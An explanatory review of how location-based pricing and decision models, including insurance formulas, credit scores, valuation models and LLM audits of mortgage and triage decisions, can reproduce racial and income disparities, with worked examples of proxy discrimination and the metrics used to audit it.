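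*Rating Automobile Insurance* (Lynch, 2021), a later presentation to state legislators, showed percentages from an insurers' trade association for minority and other neighbourhoods, under the heading "Analysis Shows No Indication of Overcharging". These are presumably loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. They were 55.0% in Chicago's minority neighbourhoods and 53.8% elsewhere in the city, 66.0% against 62.6% in Missouri, 70.2% against 66.0% in Texas, and 57.2% against 58.5% in Illinois outside Chicago. If minority neighbourhoods were paying 20% too much, their loss ratios should be clearly lower than those elsewhere, so the figures cast real doubt on the claim of overcharging, especially in Missouri. But they average over all companies and all kinds of customer, so they could hide large gaps at particular insurers, and outsiders can't check them without the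 underlying records. The reporters had given the industry their data and code and invited it to release losses by company.

### What the California regulator did

California's regulator called the study flawed but then based a new way of reviewing insurers' filings on its method. ProPublica's *California Regulators Require Auto Insurers To Adjust Rates* reports that the state made Nationwide and USAA change their rates in September 2017.

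The gap arose from a rule for ZIP codes with little data. A California insurer may price a ZIP code from its own claims only if it has at least 6,000 over a set period. Otherwise the insurer must add the state's data, and if there are still too few claims, it may group the ZIP code with neighbouring ones. Companies could choose the neighbours, and some used K-means, a machine-learning clustering method. These groups were mostly rural and relatively white, and some got a lower risk rating than the state's accident data justified. Much of the gap therefore came from undeserved discounts for white areas rather than surcharges on minority ones. No input concerned race, and the gap could arise without anyone intending it.

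The regulator said Nationwide had made a "procedural error" and USAA had failed to apply up-to-date industry figures where its own data were thin. It expected the changes to largely erase the two companies' gaps, but it ordered no refunds and said it had found no valid legal issue. Nationwide denied any connection with the study, although its filing included quotes for the "ProPublica risk example". USAA said it had finished its calculations before the new figures came out. This is the only case in this section where a regulator examined the formula itself, and it found an error in the area the outside audit had identified.

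### Michigan and Britain

Michigan had already banned insurers from using ZIP codes, as the Illinois legislators wanted to do, but it still let them group risks "by territory". The Markup's *How We Investigated Car Insurance Loopholes in Michigan* (2024) reports that drivers in Black neighbourhoods, especially around Detroit, continued to pay far more because of where they lived. The law also banned credit scores, but insurers were already using "insurance scores", which draw on much of the same information. The Markup was testing for disparate impact, so its analysis provides little evidence on whether higher claims might justify the higher prices.

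In Britain, the charity Citizens Advice made a similar complaint in *Discriminatory Pricing* (2022). It compared car insurance quotes across postcodes and found that drivers paid at least £280 a year more in areas where more than half of residents were people of colour. Local crime, road accidents and deprivation did not account for the difference. Insurers replied that they do not use ethnicity to set prices, which is compatible with the finding. The charity had no data on insurers' payouts by postcode, so its adjustment for risk is weaker than the American one. An area's accident count, for example, includes crashes by people driving through and omits those its residents have elsewhere.

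### Homeowners' insurance in 2026

In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America examined home insurance prices across the United States in *Redlined* (Cornelissen, Heller and colleagues, 2026). Home insurers also price by formula, often with a separate rate for each ZIP code or even census tract. The report used 216,151 quotes bought from Quadrant, covering 32,978 ZIP codes and about six large insurers in each state. Every quote was for the same imaginary customer, with an average credit score and a 20-year-old house that would cost $350,000 to rebuild, and only the location changed. The report classed a ZIP code as Black, Hispanic or white according to its largest group of households, even if that group was not a majority.

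The average annual premium was $3,184 in white ZIP codes, $3,684 in Black ones and $4,134 in Hispanic ones. To see how much of this risk could explain, they fitted a regression to the premiums:

log(premium) = effect of the ZIP code's largest group + effects of the controls + effect of the state + error.

The group effect is the gap that remains between ZIP codes with the same values of the controls. The table shows how it changed as more controls were added.

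| Controls | Black ZIP codes against white | Hispanic ZIP codes against white |
|---|---|---|
| None | +16% | +30% |
| State | +12% | +9% |
| State and weather risk | +15% | +14% |
| State, weather risk, housing age and density, frequency and size of claims | +10% | +11% |

Comparing areas within the same state removes two-thirds of the Hispanic gap, because many Hispanic households live in Florida and Texas, where home insurance is expensive for everyone. The last row shows that insurers charge about $320 to $350 a year more in Black and Hispanic areas than these measures of risk can account for. The Consumer Federation of America's *Redlined Report Appendices C and D* concedes that the method does not prove a causal link, but asks the industry what explains the gap if neither race nor these risks do.

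The measures of risk may be too crude. The weather variable is a federal estimate of the total annual damage expected in a census tract, not the risk to a particular house. Claims data cover only 2018 to 2022 and were missing for 23% of ZIP codes, so the team estimated the missing values statistically. Figures in the appendix also weaken the case that premiums in Black areas are too high for the risk. Insurers paid a claim on about 7.9% of policies a year there, compared with 5.5% in white areas, though the average claim was smaller, at $16,176 compared with $18,989. Multiplying the claim rate by the average claim gives a rough annual cost per policy of $1,280 in Black ZIP codes and $1,040 in white ones. That 23% difference is larger than the 16% difference in premiums.

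The regression can still show a 10% gap because it estimates how much premiums rise with claims, rather than assuming that they should rise in step. If premiums respond only weakly to recent local claims, the regression will attribute most of the gap to the group effect. Neither calculation is decisive. Past claims come from the houses people own, which may be in worse repair than the standard house in the quotes. If so, past claims overstate the risk of insuring the standard house. For Hispanic ZIP codes, the same multiplication gives a cost only about 3% higher than in white ones, so claims in those five years explain little of a 30% gap. But an insurer in a hurricane zone has to charge for disasters that may not happen in any given five years.

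The most striking local figures are not adjusted for risk. Premiums in Black ZIP codes were 74% higher than in white ones in Michigan, where someone moving from Ann Arbor to a Black neighbourhood in Detroit could expect to pay over $1,500 a year more for the same cover. In Pennsylvania they were 57% higher, or $1,048 a year. Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Homeowners in Black neighborhoods are paying more for insurance* (2026) calls Pittsburgh "a troubling example", but the federation's tables have no separate figure for the city. Their Pennsylvania figure covers the whole state, and Philadelphia, which has far more Black residents, must dominate it. In North Carolina and Mississippi, premiums in Black ZIP codes were lower than in white ones, by 32% and 10%. Cornelissen and colleagues attribute these negative gaps partly to the lack of adjustment for local risk, so the Michigan and Pennsylvania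 figures need the same caution.

Florida had the largest premium gap for Hispanic areas, at 58% or $5,014 a year. *Hispanic Neighborhoods in Florida Pay Much Higher Premiums, Consumer Group Says* (Rabb, 2026) reports that the state's insurance regulator rejected the idea that racial discrimination causes the gap, and that a former president of the Latin American Association of Insurance Agents also questioned the report. They have a point about the 58%, since many of Florida's Hispanic neighbourhoods are around Miami, where hurricanes are a serious threat. In Washington State, where the Hispanic gap was 18%, the insurance regulator's office was "deeply concerned", according to CNHI's *Homeowners of Color Pay Higher Insurance Costs*.

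Data on quoted prices also omit people who never get a quote. In 2025 Maryland's regulator found that Erie Insurance had used undisclosed incentives to discourage its agents from selling in mainly Black communities, particularly in Baltimore. Such exclusion could be severe even in a city where quoted prices show no disparity between neighbourhoods.

The federation wants states to forbid pricing by ZIP code or any smaller area, so that more people share each risk. Larger territories would shrink price gaps within cities, but Chicago's experience with a single price suggests that a gap can remain between a city and its surroundings. If insurers may still charge more across a whole city, people in a city with many Black residents will still pay more. Larger territories also make people in safer places pay for those in riskier ones, which seems fairer when the risk is burglary than when some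 owners have chosen to build on an exposed coast.

### Credit scores in North Carolina

American lenders outside the mortgage market are generally not allowed to record an applicant's race, so auditors often substitute the racial make-up of the applicant's ZIP code. Sandy, Chance and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions*, using the credit scores of 497,949 people in North Carolina. The data are from March 2010, so the paper is best read as a demonstration of a method. The scores come from VantageScore 3.0, a statistical model that rates people from 300 to 850 on how likely they are to fall at least 90 days behind on a bill within two years. VantageScore discloses the kinds of information it uses and their rough weights (payment history counts for 40%) but keeps the formula secret.

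Before any adjustment, the average score was 648 in the tenth of the sample from ZIP codes with the smallest share of white mortgage applicants and 708 in the tenth with the largest share. Much of this 60-point gap reflects differences in credit records, since people in the first group had more than twice the rate of past-due accounts than those in the second.

The team first tried to imitate the hidden formula with a linear regression on 13 items from each person's credit file, such as the age of the oldest account and the number of cards close to their limit. This reproduced about 75% of the variation in scores. They then added the racial shares of the person's ZIP code:

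score = a + b₁ × (payment record) + … + b₁₃ × (available credit) + c × (Black share of the ZIP code) + (other groups' shares) + error.

For people with the same credit file, the predicted credit score was an estimated 0.22 points lower on average for each additional percentage point of Black residents in their ZIP code. The score was 9.2 points lower in a ZIP code that is 45.2% Black than in one that is 3.5% Black (the 90th and 10th percentiles of the sample). The gap was 8.7 points when measured using the racial make-up of mortgage applicants, which lenders must disclose, and 4.3 to 4.7 points among people who already had a mortgage. There was no sign of lower scores in Hispanic areas, and scores were higher in areas with more Asian residents.

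A nine-point difference is small on a 550-point scale, but it matters to people near a cut-off. Sandy and colleagues note that the mortgage financiers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac typically set a minimum score of 620, and a borrower below it might be refused or pay a higher rate.

The nine points may reflect what the regression leaves out, and should not be read as a penalty for living in a Black neighbourhood. VantageScore does not list location among its inputs. Its formula computes a score from a credit file, and the regression only approximates that formula, leaving a quarter of the variation unexplained. If people in Black neighbourhoods more often have some feature that the formula counts and the 13 items miss, such as a recent missed payment rather than an old one, its effect will appear in the regression as an effect of the ZIP code.

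The paper's second test found almost no sign that the regression's weights were partly standing in for race. The team refitted the regression using only 71 ZIP codes where at least 97.1% of mortgage applicants were white. They reasoned that if the original weights were partly standing in for race, the new ones would give people in Black areas higher scores. The average prediction for the ZIP codes with the most Black applicants was 658.9 with the original weights and 658.7 with the new ones.

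This result is less reassuring than it looks because the regression predicts the score, not repayment. VantageScore applies the same formula to everyone, so refitting in white areas should recover roughly that formula, including any weight it gives to a stand-in for race. A more telling test would refit a model of who actually repaid. Repayment records would also show whether the scores are calibrated in both kinds of area. The paper has no such records, so its finding concerns only the scores people got after adjustment for credit history, not whether those scores were wrong. Other researchers have studied that question using people with short credit histories, whose scores are noisy. A later section covers this problem of uneven data.

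### Automated home valuations

An automated valuation model (AVM) estimates what a house would sell for without an appraiser's input, usually using a statistical or machine-learned model fitted to past sales. Lenders use AVMs because they are cheap and fast. AVMs also remove the bias of appraisers who undervalue a house because of its owner or its street. In *Racial Disparities in Automated Valuation Models*, Zhu, Neal and Young examined whether the models were equally accurate in majority-Black and majority-white neighbourhoods.

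Their study is about errors. They measured the size of an error as a percentage of the price:

Percentage error = |estimated value − sale price| ÷ sale price.

Measuring a model's error as a percentage of the sale price, rather than in dollars, can change which houses appear to have the larger errors. An error of $20,000 on a house that sells for $100,000 is 20%, while an error of $30,000 on a $400,000 house is 7.5%. Percentages are the more sensible measure for an owner or a lender, because the size of a loan depends on the value of the house. But the same error in dollars is a larger percentage of a cheaper house's price, so neighbourhoods with cheaper houses, which on average include majority-Black neighbourhoods in the United States, tend to show larger percentage errors.

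Zhu and colleagues found that home-value models made larger errors in majority-Black neighbourhoods, even after adding data on property condition and using more sophisticated machine-learning methods to analyse the errors. The models used neither the neighbourhood's majority race nor the buyer's. Missing data on condition is the obvious innocent explanation for such a gap, since two houses with the same floor area and age may sell for very different prices if one has a new kitchen and the other has a leaking roof. If houses in Black neighbourhoods vary more in condition, perhaps because owners there have had less access to credit for repairs, a model that ignores condition will make larger errors there. The added data and methods did give a more accurate picture of how large the errors were and what contributed to them.

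The measure doesn't show whether a valuation is too high or too low, which determines who is harmed. A valuation that is too low can cost a seller money or stop an owner from refinancing. One that is too high can lead a buyer to borrow more than the house is worth. Two neighbourhoods with the same percentage error could have opposite problems, so an audit would ideally report over- and undervaluation separately.

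The sale price is also an imperfect standard. If buyers pay less for a house because it is in a Black neighbourhood, a model that predicts the price exactly will have no error, but the lower value will carry over into the next owner's loan. This is a form of label bias, a gap between the recorded outcome that a model learns from and the one that matters. Insurance claims and repayment records have weaknesses too, but an insurer's payout doesn't depend on buyers' opinions of the neighbourhood as a house price does.

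## Where else have such differences been found: hospitals, schools, ride services and aid?

Insurers and lenders use models to set prices and turn people down, while hospitals and aid agencies more often use them to allocate scarce resources. Even an accurate prediction can then send help to the wrong neighbourhood, as nearly happened at a hospital in Chicago.

### Case managers at a Chicago hospital

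At the end of 2017, data scientists in the University of Chicago's hospital system began building a model to predict how long patients would stay, according to a *Nature* feature reposted by The Living Library. They trained it on three years of patient records. The hospital wanted to identify patients who could probably go home soon and assign each one a case manager to remove anything that might delay discharge.

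In UChicago Medicine's interview *How to make software algorithms for health care fair and equal*, the physician and ethicist Marshall Chin describes what happened next. The first version used only clinical data. Adding the patient's ZIP code made the predictions more accurate, but patients from poor or mainly African-American neighbourhoods tended to stay longer, so the case managers would have gone mostly to white, educated and affluent patients. The team noticed this before the hospital acted on the model and took the problem to the hospital's diversity and equity committee. Together they pushed for formal equity checks on new algorithms. Chin does not say how much accuracy the ZIP code added or how many patients the plan would have affected.

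The trouble came from the rule that gave extra help to patients with short predicted stays, and nothing in this account suggests that the predictions for poor neighbourhoods were wrong. Deleting the ZIP code would have reduced accuracy and might have changed little, because other inputs can act as proxy variables for the same information. The hospital could instead have kept the model and sent case managers to patients with long predicted stays. Chin suggests setting different cut-offs for different groups so that each gets its share of case managers.

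One defence of the original rule is that a case manager can probably solve a small problem quickly for someone who is almost ready to leave, while a very sick patient will stay whatever the manager does. But this is an argument for targeting avoidable delays, which a model of total length of stay doesn't separate from medical need.

### Exam grades in Scotland and England

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the pandemic. Schools instead gave each pupil a grade and ranked the pupils within each grade. Exam boards then adjusted the grades using a statistical formula that relied on each school's past results. People had designed the formula, so it was not a machine-learned model, although Schools Week (2020) calls it a computer algorithm. It lowered around 40% of the grades schools had submitted for A levels, the exams that decide most university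 places.

A grade based on a school's past results depends partly on where the pupil lives, because many schools draw their pupils from nearby. If nobody at a school has earned the top grade, A*, for several years, a formula that reproduces the school's record will award no A* this year either, however good the best pupil is. Schools Week reported on results day that Ofqual, England's exam regulator, expected its method not to widen gaps between social groups, "assuming that centre level demographics are stable over time". That may be right for averages, but it doesn't help a pupil who is much stronger than her predecessors.

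Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) divides A-level students into three groups of roughly equal size, using an index of child poverty in the area where each student lives. The table shows the percentage of entries that reached each grade.

| Home area | A or above: 2019 exams | A or above: schools' grades, 2020 | A or above: formula, 2020 | C or above: 2019 exams | C or above: schools' grades, 2020 | C or above: formula, 2020 |
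|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most deprived third | 20.0 | 31.4 | 21.0 | 72.6 | 85.0 | 74.6 |
| Middle third | 24.0 | 35.8 | 24.6 | 77.2 | 87.7 | 78.2 |
| Least deprived third | 27.6 | 39.7 | 28.3 | 80.3 | 89.3 | 81.0 |

The formula lowered the share of grades at C or above by 10.4 percentage points for the most deprived third and 8.3 points for the least deprived. At A or above, the least deprived third lost more, 11.4 points compared with 10.4, but the most deprived third lost a larger proportion of the top grades their schools had submitted, 33% compared with 29%.

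The gap between the least and most deprived thirds of students in the share getting a C or above was 7.7 percentage points in the 2019 exams, 6.4 with the formula and 4.3 with the grades schools proposed. The formula therefore narrowed the 2019 gap slightly, but by less than the schools' grades would have. Whether that was unfair depends on whether the teachers were right. Ofqual cites research showing that teachers overestimate disadvantaged students more than others, and points out that there is less room to be generous to students who mostly get high grades already.

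Nobody can settle the question or check equal opportunity, because the students never sat the exams. A later Ofqual evaluation, *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, looked at students whose two grades were three grades apart and concluded that no particular group was systematically and substantially more likely to be among them.

Scotland had adjusted its grades too, and Schools Week reported that the process there had disproportionately affected disadvantaged pupils. The Scottish government abandoned the adjusted grades in August 2020, and ministers in London followed within days. In England, students received the higher of the school's grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). This protected strong pupils at weak schools, but it also made grades much higher overall. Under the schools' grades alone, the share of A-level entries at A or above was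 11 to 12 percentage points higher than in 2019 in all three groups.

### Ride-hailing in Chicago and Spain

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft charge for distance and time, and raise the price when requests in an area outnumber the available drivers. Chicago requires them to publish trip data without information about the riders. In *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms*, Pandey and Caliskan (2020) started with about 100 million of these trips, from November 2018 to September 2019, and kept about 68 million after dropping shared rides and incomplete records.

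They averaged the fare per mile in each of 1,159 census tracts, then split the tracts at a threshold t, such as 20% non-white residents, and compared the two sides:

d(t) = (mean fare per mile in tracts below t − mean fare per mile in tracts above t) ÷ standard deviation of fares.

They repeated this for every threshold and took a weighted average of the results. For the non-white share of residents, the average was −0.32 by drop-off tract and −0.22 by pick-up tract. Drop-off fares were thus about a third of a standard deviation higher in the less white tracts. If fares followed a bell curve in both groups, a random tract from the less white group would have higher fares than a random tract from the other group about 59% of the time. The figure for poverty was similar (−0.28 for drop-offs). The difference by age was larger, with higher fares in tracts that had fewer residents over 40 (0.69).

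These gaps are modest, and slow roads could explain much of them. Trips to less white tracts also took longer per mile, by almost the same margin (−0.31), and the companies charge for time. Pandey and Caliskan measured the gaps in fare and time separately and did not compare fares on trips of equal speed. They also didn't adjust for trip length, although a fixed starting charge makes short trips more expensive per mile.

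Taxi fares, which the researchers examined for comparison, had no significant association with a tract's non-white share or its poverty. Because taxi meters also run in slow traffic, the companies' dynamic pricing is a more likely cause of the fare differences than traffic. However, the taxi records were poor. More than 1,000 rides had a recorded fare of over $1,000 a mile, and the researchers had to discard the outliers.

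Fares were generally higher in busy tracts, as one would expect with dynamic pricing, but the poorer and less white tracts had higher fares despite having fewer trips. Pandey and Caliskan suspect a shortage of drivers, either because drivers avoid these areas or because the companies pay bonuses to work elsewhere. Fares were higher where crime was higher, which fits the first explanation. Testing either one would require records of ride requests and drivers' locations, but the city publishes only completed trips. The data also don't show whether riders were residents or visitors, who pay the same fares.

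Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms from the outside, examined Uber, Cabify and Bolt in Spain. Its report, *(Un)Fairness in Mobility*, gives a correlation of 0.37 between price and income, "with higher fares in low-income areas". A positive correlation would normally mean higher fares in richer areas, so Eticas presumably left off a minus sign. It worked with two taxi-sector groups (Eticas, 2024), which have an interest in the result.

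Ride services can differ between neighbourhoods in availability as well as price. In 2026 Eticas reported an audit in which a ride service was unavailable 27% of the time in Roma neighbourhoods. Fare records like Chicago's would not show this, just as records of insurance quotes leave out people who never get one. The 27% is evidence of a disparity only if the service was available more often in other neighbourhoods at the same hours.

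### Poverty maps from satellite images

Governments and aid agencies often lack recent household surveys of the places they want to help. Researchers therefore train a model on satellite images of places that have survey data, then use it to estimate wealth elsewhere. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, documented disparities between urban and rural areas in such maps and traced their effects on policies that rely on the maps.

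An invented example shows how this can happen. An agency can afford to help two of four districts with equal populations. The model recognises paved roads and dense buildings, so it can tell town from countryside but not a rich part of town from a poor one.

| District | True wealth | Wealth on the map | Should get aid | Gets aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich town district | 90 | 60 | No | No |
| Poor town district | 30 | 60 | Yes | No |
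| Better-off villages | 50 | 35 | No | Yes |
| Poor villages | 20 | 35 | Yes | Yes |

The map is right on average for both the town and the countryside, but it contains no information about who is poor within the town, and the poor town district loses its aid to villages that are better off. A developer who reported only the correlation between the map's estimates and true wealth across the four districts (0.47) could still fairly say that the map was informative.

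Checking accuracy separately for town and countryside would expose the problem, but fixing it is harder. The agency could reserve part of the budget for towns, but it would still need something other than the map, such as a small survey, to choose among the town districts. A better model might also help if wealth differences within towns are visible from above, for example in roof size, though a poor family in a solid old apartment block will probably remain hard to spot.

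### Language models and the applicant's neighbourhood

In the cases described so far, people in different places also differ in other ways, and most of the arguments are about those differences. Large language models, which produce text in response to written instructions, allow a cleaner test because an auditor can submit the same case twice, changing only the neighbourhood, and compare the answers.

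In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real mortgage applications from 2023 that American lenders had denied, all from census tracts with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They copied each application but replaced its tract with a mostly white one in the same metropolitan area, with a similar income relative to that area. Only the tract's relative income and minority share of the population changed, while the applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same. Four small open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, had to approve or deny each version and give reasons.

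The table shows how many percentage points more often each model denied the minority-tract version, averaged over 15 combinations of state and ethnic group. The instructions for the second column told the model to disregard the neighbourhood's make-up. Those for the third told it to act as a fair-lending examiner and warned that considering the make-up would be illegal.

| Model | No extra instruction | Told to disregard the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
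|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | near 0 | 1.8 |

The widest gap was for Hispanic tracts in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the Hispanic-tract versions and 34.0% of the white-tract ones. Mistral-7B's reasons for denial differed by tract, although the model looks fair in the table. When it denied both versions of a New York application, it cited the catch-all reason "Other" for 51.3% of the Hispanic-tract versions and 7.7% of the white-tract ones. Unlike a debt ratio, "Other" gives an applicant nothing to dispute. Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history more often in some minority tracts, although the applications contained no credit history.

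Because the models gave the same answer every time to the same text, chance cannot explain these gaps, but they may be a different size in real lending. The models received the tract's minority share as a number, so they did not have to infer it from an address. They did not receive a credit score, which might have given the neighbourhood more influence than it would have in a full file. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that they wrapped the instructions in a format the models weren't trained on, which may have weakened the anti-bias instructions in particular. Lenders would be more likely to use larger models than those tested. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae now require lenders to document and oversee their AI systems, under rules issued in December 2025 and April 2026.

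A neighbourhood's name alone can influence a model. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, asked seven models how safe it is to walk alone at night in 186 neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles. Six gave nearly the same rating everywhere when they had only map coordinates. Adding names lowered the ratings more in areas with more Black residents (in Chicago) or Hispanic residents (in Los Angeles), and the Los Angeles pattern held after adjusting for violent crime and income. But the ratings made with names also tracked recorded crime, so hiding the names would remove useful information along with the stereotype. The models rated places, not applicants, though a landlord's screening tool could easily mix the two.

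Information about a person can also affect which places a model recommends. Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, asked seven models to recommend ZIP codes to home buyers in four American cities and varied the buyer's stated race. For each race and city, at least one model favoured areas where more residents shared the buyer's race. Estate agents who do this break the Fair Housing Act. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which their makers have since replaced several times.

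Medical triage gave a less expected result, with one model more likely to lower the urgency rating of children from better-off areas. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, had models rate the urgency of 352 children's emergency cases on a five-level scale. They then added one phrase about the child's circumstances to each case, told the models to ignore such information, and had them rate the cases again. When the phrase described a neighbourhood with little deprivation, Qwen2.5-7B rated 13.6% of the cases as less urgent than before and 2.6% as more urgent. For a highly deprived neighbourhood, the figures were 7.4% and 6.8%. After the team fine-tuned the model on triage cases, it downgraded 5.1% of cases for the better-off neighbourhood and 1.1% for the deprived one.

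Not all of these changes are due to neighbourhood. Adding that the child arrived on an ordinary weekday changed the original model's rating in 19.9% of cases, more often than either neighbourhood phrase did. Almost any extra text seems able to change the rating, so a fair test compares two neighbourhood phrases with each other rather than comparing one phrase with no added text. Larger models were no more consistent. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest tested, changed its rating in 57% of trials with phrases about neighbourhood, income, insurance or housing, and the change was more than one level in 22% of trials.

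Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, tested whether a model's medical advice changes with the patient's country. Gemini 3.5 Flash read the same description of a patient with a two-week headache and blurred vision 30 times in each condition. It recommended the emergency room in 30% of runs when the prompt was in English and gave no location, 6.7% when the prompt placed the patient in Tokyo, and 0% when it placed the patient in Mumbai. The model scored the symptoms as about equally severe whatever the language of the prompt, so Wong concludes that it was applying each country's customs about where to seek care. The advice for Tokyo may be good, since patients in Japan commonly go to a clinic first.

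Wong also thinks that the model infers the country from the language, and recommends stating the location. The results support this explanation only in part. Even with the patient's location given as the United States, the model recommended the emergency room for the same symptoms in 40% of runs in English, 46.7% in Japanese and 96.7% in Chinese.

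## How can a model reproduce race or income through location alone?

A model can favour one racial or income group without any data on race or income. This happens when the groups tend to live in different places and the outcome that the model predicts differs between those places. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), an early paper on fair classification, calls this redundant encoding and gives redlining as one example.

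### A worked example

Suppose a lender serves two areas. Area 1 has 800 loan applicants from group A and 200 from group B, and Area 2 has 200 from group A and 800 from group B. In the past, loan officers approved 40% of applicants from Area 1 and 70% from Area 2, treating the two groups alike within each area. The lender then trains a model to predict these decisions. Because an applicant's address helps predict them, the model also approves 40% of applicants in Area 1 and 70% in Area 2.

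| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in Area 1 | 320 of 800 | 80 of 200 |
| Approved in Area 2 | 140 of 200 | 560 of 800 |
| Approved overall | 460 of 1,000 (46%) | 640 of 1,000 (64%) |

The model has no information about group, yet group B's approval rate is 18 points higher. The gap is the product of two differences:

gap = (share of A living in Area 1 − share of B living in Area 1) × (approval rate in Area 2 − approval rate in Area 1) = (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.18.

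If either difference were zero, there would be no gap. If each area held 600 of one group and 400 of the other, the gap would be 6 points, so the same model can look fair in a mixed city and unfair in a segregated one. A cut-off can widen the gap. If the lender approved everyone from areas with an approval rate above 50% and nobody else, it would approve 20% of group A and 80% of group B.

The approval rates may differ because people in Area 1 have more trouble repaying, or because loan officers avoided the area based on who lived there. In the second case, the records suffer from label bias. The arithmetic of fitting the model is the same either way, so it can't show which explanation is correct.

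*B-Fair* (2026) reports that liability premiums for car insurance in Chicago are highest in the ZIP codes with the highest minority share. Premiums and minority share both cluster in space, with a Moran's I above 0.40. This measure of spatial autocorrelation is close to zero when high and low values are scattered at random. The comparison comes before any adjustment for risk, so it doesn't explain why the two patterns overlap.

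### Rebuilding a deleted address

Suppose the lender deletes the address but keeps a record of the school each applicant attended, and that 90% of people in each area, whatever their group, went to the local school. A model that uses the school instead will approve 43% of applicants from Area 1's school and 67% of those from Area 2's. That works out at 49% of group A and 61% of group B, so deleting the address removes only about a third of the gap.

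The model might also receive the supermarket where each applicant shops and the bus route she takes, each of which also points to the right area for 90% of people. If the three inputs make mistakes independently, the area that most of them indicate is right 97% of the time. The approval rates return to 47% and 63%, almost what they were with the address. Real inputs tend to be wrong about the same people, so each new one adds less than this, but real models often have dozens or hundreds of inputs.

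Some inputs can reveal roughly where a person lives, even without an address. *Urban Dynamics Through the Lens of Human Mobility* (2023) used phone records without home addresses for several cities, so it took each user's home to be the place that person visited most at weekends and on weekday nights. *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals* (2025) tries to infer people's social characteristics from the purposes and order of their trips. It is meant to help transport planners check, for example, whether a new line reaches underserved communities, but a lender with the same data could make the same inferences. Images and text can carry similar information. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) gives the example of a photograph that an insurer uses to assess roof damage but that also shows expensive cars.

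*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) removed a census tract's relative income from a mortgage lending model and refitted it. The model's fairness score fell only from 0.6573 to 0.6563, and the disparity between protected groups remained statistically significant. Either other inputs made up for the missing variable or tract income had never mattered much to this model, and the score alone can't show which.

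### Measuring how much the inputs reveal

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed a test that needs no access to the lender's model. The auditor takes the inputs and trains a classifier of her own to predict each person's group from them. She scores it by the balanced error rate, which gives both groups equal weight however small one of them is:

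BER = ½ × (share of A that the classifier labels B + share of B that it labels A).

Guessing gives a balanced error rate (BER) of 50%. In the example, labelling everyone in Area 1 as A and everyone in Area 2 as B gives 20%. With the address deleted, predicting the group from the school alone still gives 26%. The auditor can run the same test with the area as the target, to see how well the remaining inputs predict it.

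The result matters because unequal decisions themselves reveal group. If the auditor guesses that every approved applicant is from group B and every refused one from group A, she is wrong about 46% of A and 36% of B, a BER of 41%. Feldman and colleagues used this idea to link the test to the "80% rule", a guideline from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Under their version of the rule, decisions have disparate impact if the disadvantaged group's success rate is no more than 80% of the other group's (here it is 72%). They proved that some decision rule based on the inputs can breach the guideline if the BER is at or below

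½ − β/8,

where β is the disadvantaged group's success rate. For β = 0.46, the threshold is about 44%. If no classifier can get below it, the lender's inputs cannot produce a disparity of that size. In practice the auditor can try only some classifiers, and a weak one that fails to find the group proves little.

Even a low BER shows only what a model could do. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) separates proxy capacity, how much an input reveals about a protected attribute, from proxy use, how much the input drives the model's predictions. An auditor can test for use by changing the input and checking whether the output changes, as Agarwal and colleagues did when they swapped the census tracts on mortgage applications. Insurance regulators face the same choice. According to *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), predicting race from an insurer's rating variables establishes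 only the potential for proxy discrimination. Regulators can instead add race to a regression that already contains the rating variables. If the weight on one of those variables then shrinks, part of its apparent predictive value came from its link with race. The Federal Trade Commission applied this logic to credit-based insurance scores in 2007.

Averages like the BER can also miss a proxy that reveals a lot about a few people, such as a ZIP code where almost everyone belongs to one group in an otherwise mixed city. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, created an artificial input like this. The group made up 20% of the population but 91% of the people in the input's most revealing tenth. Yet the input's AUC, a standard measure of how well it separates members from non-members, was 0.52, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

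Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, therefore looks only at the most revealing part of an input. The test flags an input if the group's share there reaches a threshold

T = Bπ ÷ (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of the whole population and B is the strength of evidence that the auditor demands, expressed as a ratio of odds. In the two-area example, π is 0.5 and the share of group A in Area 1 is 0.8. Sharma's synthetic tests use B = 19, which would set the threshold at 95% and let the address through. With B = 3, which Sharma uses on census data, the threshold is 75% and the test flags the address. So an input that produces an 18-point gap may or may not count as a proxy, depending on a number that Sharma leaves to the institution.

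### Judging a person by the area's average

When a model has little data about a person beyond their address, its prediction is roughly the average for their area. Suppose an insurer prices by area alone. In one area, 700 careful drivers cost it $200 each a year and 300 careless ones cost it $1,000 each, so it charges everyone the average, $440. In another, 900 drivers are careful and 100 are careless, so everyone pays $280. The insurer breaks even in both areas, but a careful driver in the first pays $240 more than they cost, and $160 more than an identical driver in the second.

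Every premium is an average over a group of drivers, since nobody knows in advance who will crash. But the first area costs more to insure in this example because it has more careless drivers, not because its roads are more dangerous, and the insurer could use driving records to tell careless drivers from careful ones.

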